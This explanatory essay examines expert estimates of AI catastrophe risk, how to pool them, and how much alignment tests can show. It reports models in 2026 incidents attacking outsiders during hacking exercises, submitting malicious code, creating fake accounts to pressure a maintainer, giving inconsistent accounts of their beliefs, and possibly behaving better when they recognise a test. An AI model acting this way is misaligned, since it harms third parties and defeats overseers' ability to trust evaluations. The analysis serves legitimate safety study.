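*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another study from the same period, seems far more alarming at first. It reports what 272 experts thought of 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers collected the answers anonymously to limit the influence of personal interests, and asked about the next five years. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance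 of causing a catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce them. With practical countermeasures, they gave five risks a chance that high.

Much of the gap between 0.3% and 10% comes from the definition of "catastrophe". Here it means more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The median expert on the standing panel gave a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The panel thought that such an event, if it happens, is equally likely to come before or after the end of 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by then.

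Adding up the 18 risks would also be wrong. If each had a 10% probability and they were independent, the probability of at least one occurring would be 85%. If a single underlying disaster would set off all of them, that probability would be 10%.

A related problem is that survey medians for the outcomes in a partition may not add up to 1. Suppose three experts consider three exclusive outcomes, and each gives 0.8 to a different one and 0.1 to each of the others. The median for every outcome is 0.1, so the medians add up to 0.3. Each expert is coherent, but the medians of coherent estimates don't have to obey the probability axioms. Means avoid this problem. In this example, the mean for each outcome is 1/3, so the means add up to 1.

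Some questions are about other people's opinions. In its first round, the panel predicted what percentage of its own members would say, in December 2030, that each of several scenarios best matched what had happened. The institute at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A critic objected that a panelist would answer "30%" whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario. The institute accepted the point and corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

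### The skeptics and the concerned

Lohn's example of a 250-fold disagreement comes from the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues wanted to find out why people disagree, not to measure what experts in general think. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned group. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

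The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Lohn describes the event as extinction, but the definition also included a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million. It excluded futures in which AI takes control and billions of people live on in a working economy, though many people who worry about AI would call such futures catastrophes.

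Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the 250-fold gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Their estimates were much closer for a group of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction and a halving of the population, to which the concerned group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%.

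Lohn fitted a shared Belief of 0.0005 to both starting figures, but nobody had asked the participants about Belief or ignorance, so the shared Belief is only a mathematical possibility. Such a fit is also easy to get, because his formula lets any two positive probabilities share a Belief that is no larger than the smaller of them. In their own explanations, the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations, so the two groups probably did differ about how strong the case for catastrophe was.

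### Combining two estimates

Lohn works through a case in which a policymaker has two experts, Anna, who says 15%, and Ben, who says 20%. How to combine these estimates depends on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on whether they saw the same evidence.

| Method | What the remainder means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Ignorance | Belief 0.32, Plausibility 1 |
| Dempster's rule | Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | 0.042 |
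| Yager's rule | Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Belief 0.03, Plausibility 0.32 |
| Average | Probability of no catastrophe | 0.175 |
| Logarithmic pooling | Probability of no catastrophe | 0.174 |

The 0.32 is right for two independent sources that can offer evidence for catastrophe but not for safety. Suppose Anna has an argument that proves catastrophe if it is sound, with a 15% chance of being sound, and Ben has an unrelated argument of the same kind with a 20% chance. Both fail with a probability of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so at least one is sound with a probability of 0.32. If both fail, nothing follows about safety, so the Plausibility stays at 1.

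If the remainder is confidence in safety, Dempster's rule multiplies the two figures for catastrophe to get 0.03 and the two for safety to get 0.68. It then discards the combinations in which the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, giving 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. The result is lower than either estimate because each expert has separate evidence of safety.

Bayes' theorem gives the same number, as Lohn says, but only if both experts started from even odds. Suppose they both started from 1%, and independent evidence raised Anna's credence to 15% and Ben's to 20%. Someone with the same prior and both pieces of evidence should then be at about 81%. If everyone had started from 10% and the experts had reached the same estimates, that person should be at about 28%. So the same two estimates can combine into a low or a high probability, depending on what the experts believed before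 they saw the evidence. A policymaker who wants to treat the estimates as independent has to ask for the experts' priors as well.

She should also be very sure that the estimates are independent. If ten researchers each say 5%, the same multiplication from even odds gives a combined probability of about one in six trillion. If each 5% were instead an independent chance of having a sound proof of catastrophe, the combined Belief would be 40%. Neither result makes sense for researchers who have read the same papers, because their estimates aren't independent.

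Yager's rule assigns to ignorance the 0.29 that Dempster's rule discards. The case for this is clearest when the sources strongly disagree, as in an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, adapted here to AI. One investigator is 99% sure that a model misbehaved because of its training data and gives 1% to a hacker. Another is 99% sure that it misbehaved because of its instructions and also gives 1% to a hacker. Each gives zero to the other's preferred explanation. Dempster's rule makes it certain that a hacker was responsible, because that is the only explanation both investigators allow. Yager's rule gives the hacker 0.0001 and leaves 0.9999 as ignorance. Dempster's rule is right if both investigators have in fact excluded the other's explanation. But it is much more likely that one of them has made a mistake, in which case Yager's answer is safer.

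The rule can also find conflict where there is none. If two experts agree that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, and neither assigns anything to ignorance, the rule gives a Belief of 0.25 in heads and an ignorance of 0.5, because it counts the coin's randomness as disagreement between the experts.

When experts have drawn different conclusions from the same articles, counting their evidence twice would be wrong, and the policymaker needs a compromise between their estimates. Averaging is natural if she thinks one of them is right but doesn't know which. Logarithmic pooling takes the square root of the product of the two figures for catastrophe, does the same for safety, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The two methods give almost the same result for Anna and Ben, but for the skeptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%, the average is 12.6% and the logarithmic pool is 1.8%.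 One very worried expert can keep the average high, whereas one very confident skeptic can pull the logarithmic pool down, and an estimate of 0 makes the pool 0 whatever the other experts think.

### Pooling first or updating first

Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling partly because it is externally Bayesian. This means that pooling the experts' estimates and then updating on new evidence gives the same answer as updating each expert's estimate and then pooling, provided the experts agree about how strongly the evidence bears on the question. Lohn mistakenly explains the term as meaning that the order in which one combines the experts does not matter.

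Suppose an experiment gives a result that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The skeptics' 0.1% rises to about 0.3%, and the concerned group's 25% to 50%.

| Method | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 30.1% | 25.1% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 5.2% |

With averaging, a committee's conclusion depends on whether it met before or after the experiment, which seems arbitrary. With logarithmic pooling it doesn't.

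The property Lohn describes would not favour logarithmic pooling anyway, because plain averaging has it too. He compares two ways of combining estimates from three experts, A, B and C. The first combines A with B, then combines the result with C. The second combines A with C and B with C, then combines the two results. With both plain averaging and logarithmic pooling, either order puts a quarter of the weight on A, a quarter on B and half on C. To treat the experts equally under either method, one has to pool all three at once or adjust the weights.

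### Whether the estimates are fit for policy

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not rely on such estimates, no matter how anyone combines them, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that someone who can't explain a probability can't provide one. They see three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

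She could argue inductively, from past cases. They reply that the precedents people have cited, such as the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, are no evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

She could argue deductively, from a theory. This works quite well for asteroids, because physicists can use the many small impacts they have observed to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and can calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture everywhere. Nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and government.

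That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the participants' written reasons read like anyone else's speculation about superintelligence.

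A forecaster could still ask to be trusted on her record, but they answer that no record could reveal a habit of exaggerating the probability of rare events. They consider two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%. By their calculation, each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

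That number is so large because they have the two forecast different events, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. About a thousand questions would then be enough if their true probabilities were spread evenly below 1%. So exaggeration of rare events is detectable, at least where there are plenty of rare events to ask about. The harder objection is that skill in forecasting bank failures or earthquakes may not carry over to superintelligence.

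Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both explanations are plausible. Their third is that some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty for giving 0 to something that happens, which encourages forecasters to avoid very low estimates. This doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

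One reader replied that uncertainty is a problem for opponents of restricting AI as well as for supporters. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event under two policies. If nobody can make such judgements reliably, they can't either. They also say that the burden of proof lies on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

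Another reader thought they had missed a worse problem. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would lower the risk, and p(doom) already includes whatever people will do about it. With asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody does anything. With AI, companies make their products more controllable in order to sell them, so it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean. The Delphi study tried to address this by asking for estimates of each risk with and without countermeasures. Its "no action" figures are vague in the way the reader described, but a pair of conditional estimates is still more useful to a government than a single p(doom).

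Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of milestones, such as test scores and economic effects. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper that introduced the institute's standing panel. They warn that the way a milestone is defined can make a forecast uninteresting. The combined forecast of over 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question's detailed terms defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

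### What forecasters have got right about AI

Many milestone forecasts have now been checked. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, about AI and other subjects. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual forecast, which supports combining estimates, at least on ordinary questions.

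Nearly all the forecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. These results favour the experts, by about 65 to 1 if the four were independent, but by much less in fact because the same surge of progress lay behind all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who must use these estimates to prefer the superforecasters', but on AI progress the experts' were more accurate.

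People closer to the field have predicted AI test scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI.

| | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
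| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were mostly close on scores but not on AI's effects on the world. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models help people make biological and similar weapons, which it did. Three-quarters of the forecasters thought that AI able to do every job would have a more than 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction. They were hardly sceptical about AI's potential effects, yet they underestimated the revenue by almost half.

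The pattern continued in 2026. METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they complete 80% of the time, counted in hours of expert work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best system to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 in April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

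In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had a correlation close to zero with people's estimates of long-term risks, so the data don't support the conclusion that those who were right about progress are more likely to be right about catastrophe. The study by Rosenberg and colleagues may help explain why. Its skeptics and concerned participants already agreed that powerful AI would probably come this century, so a forecaster can be quite right about how fast it is coming without having shown anything about whether people will survive it.

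## Learning from tests whether an AI system is aligned

Testing AI systems directly gives firmer evidence than other people's forecasts. The results bear on one part of the researcher's worst case, that a powerful AI has goals in conflict with ours, though they can't show whether humanity will survive. An alignment test has to show whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers much harder than showing what the model can do.

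### Elimination and loss of credence

A test result rules out a hypothesis if the result could not have happened were the hypothesis true. If the result was possible under the hypothesis but more likely under its rivals, it only makes the hypothesis less credible.

A case from July 2026 shows both effects. UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models that had access to the real internet, and in 10 runs a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of those runs were by Claude Mythos 5, which did the exercise 43 times according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

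These nine runs rule out the hypothesis that Mythos 5 behaves well everywhere. It remains strictly possible that the model misbehaves in 1 run in 100, but hardly anyone would still believe it. If it were true and the runs were independent, the probability of nine or more failures in 43 would be about one in 2.4 billion.

Ruling out a possibility is also only as reliable as the observation used to rule it out. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four older models would sabotage AI safety research. A language model acting as judge flagged a few runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of these runs and found that every flag in the sample was a mistake. The researchers write that they "cannot completely rule out" that some of this behaviour was attempted sabotage, but that their "best guess" is that the models had misunderstood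 the scenarios. The first phrase describes what the evidence leaves open, and the second gives the explanation they find most probable.

### Three hypotheses and 500 clean tests

Suppose a developer is considering three hypotheses about a new model:

- A: it behaves well everywhere.
- B: it misbehaves in 1 run in 100, under test and elsewhere alike.
- C: it behaves well under test and badly elsewhere.

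Her credences are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. She then runs 500 independent tests, and the model behaves well in all of them. This result was certain under A and C, but had a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, under B. Bayes' rule gives the new credences in the last column.

| Hypothesis | Starting credence | Probability of 500 clean tests | Product | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.940 |
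| B | 0.15 | 0.0066 | 0.00099 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.059 |

C has become more probable, although the tests don't favour it over A. B lost nearly all its credence, and A and C gained in proportion to their earlier probabilities. A was 16 times as probable as C before the tests and still is. More tests of the same kind can't change that ratio, so her credence in A can never rise above 0.80 / 0.85, or about 0.941.

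If she reports her credences, she can truthfully say she is now more confident that the model is aligned, because the probability that something is wrong with it has fallen from 20% to 6%. But the probability that its next real run goes wrong may have risen. Suppose that under C the model misbehaves in half its real runs. Before the tests, the probability was 0.15 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.65%. Now it is 2.94%, because almost all the risk came from C even before the tests.

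A single failure would have eliminated both A and C, leaving her certain of B and expecting only 1% of real runs to go wrong. That conclusion would be foolish, because after a failure she should also suspect that the model misbehaves occasionally under test and more often elsewhere, which none of her three hypotheses allows. She needs a catch-all hypothesis here as much as in a forecast of catastrophe.

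If she reports only open possibilities, her list is the same after 500 clean tests as it was before the first. "We can't rule out that the model behaves badly outside our tests" was already true before she started, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether she had run any tests. If she treated any hypothesis with a credence below 0.5% as ruled out, she would remove B from the list and keep C.

On the weighted-possibilities reading, B can lose so much weight and still be open because it covers many detailed scenarios, which differ in which runs go wrong. (The network's parameters may already determine this for any given input, but she can't do the calculation.) The clean results eliminate the scenarios in which at least one of the 500 tests would have failed, and these held 99.3% of B's weight. The other 0.7% is on scenarios in which a model that misbehaves in 1 run in 100 happened to pass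 every test. The tests eliminated no scenario that belongs to A or C.

### How much a clean run is worth

The example assumes that the tests are independent and that a model inclined to misbehave has a fair opportunity to do so. Real tests often don't meet these assumptions.

After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether eight models would attack outsiders in simulated hacking exercises (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did so in 500 runs, the same number as in the example, but these were 100 scenarios run five times each. If a model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the repetitions add no evidence. The probability of a clean record if B is true is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, and the developer's credence in B would fall only from 0.15 to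 0.06.

GPT-5.5 also sometimes prepared an attack without delivering it. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, not harm or the limits of the task, so its record also fits the hypothesis that it would have delivered the attack if doing so had been easier. Refusals cause a similar problem. Two of the four models that Souly and colleagues tested for sabotage often refused to help with the safety research. Those refusals don't show whether the models would have sabotaged a task they accepted, so there were fewer useful tests than runs.

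Failure rates also depend on what the testers count. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes its own simulated hacking exercise, in which the newer model Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the same model tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and it warns that its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure is wrong, because a claim such as "it misbehaves in 1 run in 100" describes a model together with a range of tasks and a definition of misbehaviour, and the rate can change if either the tasks or the definition changes.

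### Evidence that separates C from A

To change the 16 to 1 ratio between A and C, the developer needs a result that is more likely under one than under the other. Mythos 5 relied on evidence that fails this requirement. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the project's maintainer was real, it often answered that he was part of the exercise, because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such files, so a real maintainer would explain the file equally well.

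Measurements of what happens inside a model might do better. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one such measurement for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, a judge concluded from internal readings that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. The figures for three other recent models ranged from 32% to 36%.

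Suppose the developer finds a similar rate in her model and thinks this result had a probability of 0.8 if C is true and 0.4 if A or B is true. Her credence in C should rise from 0.059 to 0.11. If she thinks the result is equally likely under all three hypotheses, because a well-behaved model would notice tests just as often, her credence shouldn't change. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect that recognising a test has on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers have little basis for choosing between 0.8 and 0.4.

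A model that recognises a test may seem more or less dangerous than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues explain that a model may take harmful actions it would avoid in reality if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, but may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is checking its alignment. They could not tell how much the second effect explains the good results of Anthropic's newer models. Opus 5.5, for example, never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, but the newer models also recognised the exercise as an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. These models may be better aligned, better at recognising tests, or both.

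Behaviour in real use is more direct evidence, because C predicts misbehaviour there. If C means that the model misbehaves in half its real runs, ten runs without misbehaviour would reduce the developer's credence in C from 0.059 to about 0.00006. If C means that it misbehaves in 1 real run in 1,000, a thousand such runs would reduce her credence only to about 0.022. Both calculations assume that she would notice any misbehaviour and that the model doesn't treat monitored use as another test.

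Real use has revealed problems that earlier checks missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, more widely as an agent. Anthropic says the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use.

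However, a failure in real use can do real harm. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that nobody should test directly whether AI would cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't. The alternative is to use a simplified model, but the model has to include whatever the argument is about. For example, if Bob argues that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, Alice can't refute him with a model in which the Moon stands still.

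Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 had a gap like this. They never included a hacking exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and gave some signs of being real and others of being simulated. Good behaviour in other exercises was therefore weak evidence about how the model would behave in one like this.

### How published assessments word their conclusions

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents, separate from UK AISI's, in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. The assessment states how likely something is, reports that something was not observed, and acknowledges that something can't be excluded, and each of these claims needs a different kind of check.

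Anthropic considers the misbehaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It gives no number and doesn't specify whether the behaviour is unlikely in any one conversation or unlikely ever to happen. The difference is large for a popular product, because a behaviour that is very unlikely in any one conversation can still happen many times across all of them.

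Anthropic also writes that it "found no evidence" that the models coordinated with one another, had goals beyond their task or tried to evade oversight. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the investigation was to find such evidence if it existed. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.2 that a model had some further goal. Her credence should fall to about 0.02 if the investigation had a 90% chance of revealing that goal, but only to about 0.15 if it had a 30% chance.

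Anthropic's own search gives reason for caution. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch that contained the fourth incident. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four is some evidence that the wider scan would have caught a fifth, though a less obvious incident would have been easier to miss.

Anthropic admits that in its simulated versions of the incidents, it "cannot eliminate the confounding fact" that whenever a model concluded it was in a simulation, it was right. The harmful actions in those experiments may therefore show a willingness to do real harm, or only a willingness to do harm in what the model correctly took for a simulation. This leaves open how to interpret the experiments, but Anthropic has no doubt that the models did something wrong.

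Anthropic had been more lenient in July, when it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic had accepted that the model believed this. If the model had been mistaken, good evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Researchers tested this by adding such evidence and rerunning the model from just before it committed to uploading malicious software. The evidence raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued in about 45% of reruns with or without it.

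This makes it much less credible that an honest mistake fully explains the model's behavior. But that behavior did depend partly on whether the situation was real. When the researchers inserted a line stating explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the software.

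The model's stated probabilities were a poor guide to what it would do. A researcher asked how likely it was that the target was real, and the model answered 5%. When asked why it was then going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2% at most. It had received no new evidence about the target, so it had no reason under Bayes' rule to change its answer. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

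In a report on sabotage that UK AISI published in April, Souly and colleagues said they found "no instances" of sabotage, called the results "initial evidence against" a tendency towards it in one of the models, and added that they might not catch a model that had the tendency. These are different kinds of statement, and all three can be true at once. "Evidence against" gives only the direction in which a credence should move, so readers still have to decide where it should end up. The developer's 500 clean tests were also evidence against the claim that her model misbehaves somewhere, yet they raised her credence in C.

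Järviniemi and colleagues write that they "cannot be confident" that the newer models would behave well in situations they don't recognise as tests. As with Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4, they don't say how confident they are. The developer could be more informative by reporting that her credence is 0.94 in A and 0.06 in C, and that none of her 500 tests could have come out differently if C were true instead of A.

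## Choosing what to do under each reading

The developer with 500 clean tests still has to decide whether to release her model. A decision rule ranks her options, and different rules require different descriptions of her uncertainty. To calculate expected value, she needs a probability for each outcome. Rules for imprecise credence require an interval or a set of probabilities, and worst-case rules require only a list of possibilities. People arguing about AI often list possibilities and then draw a conclusion that requires a probability.

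### One precaution under several rules

Suppose taking a precaution means losing 1 unit but prevents a loss of 100 units if a danger is real. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 100 times the credence in the danger. With it, the loss is 1 whatever happens, so the precaution has the higher expected value whenever the credence is above 0.01. A person with a credence of 0.02 should take the precaution, and a person with a credence of 0.001 should not, though the second person can still agree that the danger is possible.

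A third person has only an interval, from the skeptics' estimate of 0.001 to the concerned group's 0.25, the two estimates with which Lohn opens his brief. Her expected loss without the precaution runs from 0.1 to 25, so she can't decide by expected value. Although 96% of the interval lies above 0.01, that settles the matter only if she treats every point in it as equally likely, which would give her a precise credence instead of just an interval.

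One rule for intervals is to choose the action with the highest minimum expected value. Her expected value is at worst −1 with the precaution and −25 without it, so she takes it. The lower end of the interval doesn't affect this choice, so she would choose the same way if her interval ran from 0.24 to 0.25. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the two ends. Under this rule, she takes the precaution as long as the upper end gets more than about 3.6% of the weight. A more permissive rule allows any action that is best on at least one probability in the interval, so she may do either.

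Worst-case rules use no probabilities. They compare the worst outcome of each action, which is a loss of 1 with the precaution and 100 without it. Suppose someone then points out that the precaution might itself cause a loss of 150. Its worst outcome is now a loss of 151, including its cost, so the rules favor going without it, although nobody has shown that the new possibility is at all likely.

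| Rule | Input | Loss with precaution | Loss without | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Credence of 0.02 | 1 | 2 | Take it |
| Expected value | Credence of 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | Decline |
| Expected value | Interval from 0.001 to 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 to 25 | Undecided |
| Highest minimum expected value | Interval from 0.001 to 0.25 | 1 | 25 | Take it |
| Worst case | The danger may be real | 1 | 100 | Take it |
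| Worst case | The precaution may also cause a loss of 150 | 151 | 100 | Decline |

Oddly, the worst-case rule also rejects every precaution that might fail, even one that works 99 times in 100. The worst outcome with such a precaution is a loss of 101, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

An expected-value calculation can include the new possibility without automatically reversing its recommendation. For someone with a credence of 0.02 in the original danger, the precaution remains worthwhile as long as its probability of causing the loss of 150 is below 1 in 150, or about 0.7%. Under the interval rule, that probability can be as high as 16%. But if she can't say anything about how likely the new possibility is and gives it an interval from 0 to 1, the precaution's minimum expected value falls to −151, and the interval rule rejects it, as the worst-case rule did.

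Belief and Plausibility can also give an interval. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would put the expected loss without the precaution between 0.1 and 99.7. However, Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, because combining judgments from experts who contradict each other can make that interpretation invalid.

### Precautionary arguments for and against a pause

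The dispute over pausing AI development resembles the last two rows of the table. One side argues that developers should stop because AI might kill everyone. The other argues that stopping is also dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

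Disaster after a pause is a serious possibility, and so is catastrophe without one. But someone who supports a pause only because catastrophe can't be ruled out has no reply to someone who opposes it because disaster after a pause can't be ruled out either. Each can always name a worse possible outcome. To make progress, they have to say which outcome is more probable and how much difference a pause would make.

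A single p(doom) doesn't show how much a precaution would reduce the risk. Suppose someone puts the probability of a loss of 100 at 10%, and a precaution that costs 1 would lower it to 9.5%. The precaution reduces the expected loss by only 0.5, so it isn't worth taking, even though 10% is ten times the break-even probability for a precaution that costs 1 and removes the risk entirely. At the same cost, a precaution that halved the risk would be well worth taking. Amodei similarly rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the probability depends on how people build and govern AI.

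Amodei opposes a halt but wants development to slow down. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This precaution is narrower than a halt, and the objection about authoritarian states has less force against it.

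The values in the calculation can matter as much as the probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much a planner acting for all of humanity should pay to reduce the risk of extinction. A realistically risk-averse planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were low, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. But the planner might accept some risk to get transformative AI if there is no limit to how much extra wealth can improve people's lives.

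As a simplified example, suppose a future without transformative AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If a future with successful AI is worth 110, expected value favours building it only when the risk of extinction is below about 9%. If that future is worth 10,000, expected value favours building it at any risk below 99%. Enormous stakes can therefore justify recklessness as easily as caution, depending on whether they lie in what AI could add or in what extinction would destroy.

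### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He wants a slogan for this rule as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He criticizes a *Nature* editorial with the message "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

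His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that freezing weather could make the rubber seals fail. The company's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected. A delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives, so it was the right decision even if the engineers were not sure of disaster.

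Price's rule follows from expected value if the cost of the precaution stays the same. A precaution is justified when the probability of the loss is at least the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. If the precaution costs 1, raising the loss from 100 to 10,000 lowers this threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001. But the threshold rises with the cost, so a precaution that costs 1,000 to avert a loss of 10,000 needs a probability of 0.1. Extreme stakes therefore make a strong case for studying and monitoring a risk, which is cheap, and a weaker one for banning the technology. Price mostly asks for the cheaper response. He wants people to take the risk seriously and recommends that one research community work on both the present and the long-term dangers of AI.

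He also suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable level of risk for AI that threatens the species. Grilo's estimate of 10⁻⁷ for extinction within ten years would just meet that bound, while the median answers in the expert surveys are far above it.

Price gives too little argument for this limit. He doesn't say what in AI corresponds to a flight. If it is the release of a powerful model, 100 releases at the limit would add up to a risk of about one in 100,000. The comparison also omits AI's benefits. A one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a medical advance made with AI could save more people than that. Someone could still defend so strict a limit by adding the premise that the future generations lost through extinction also count.

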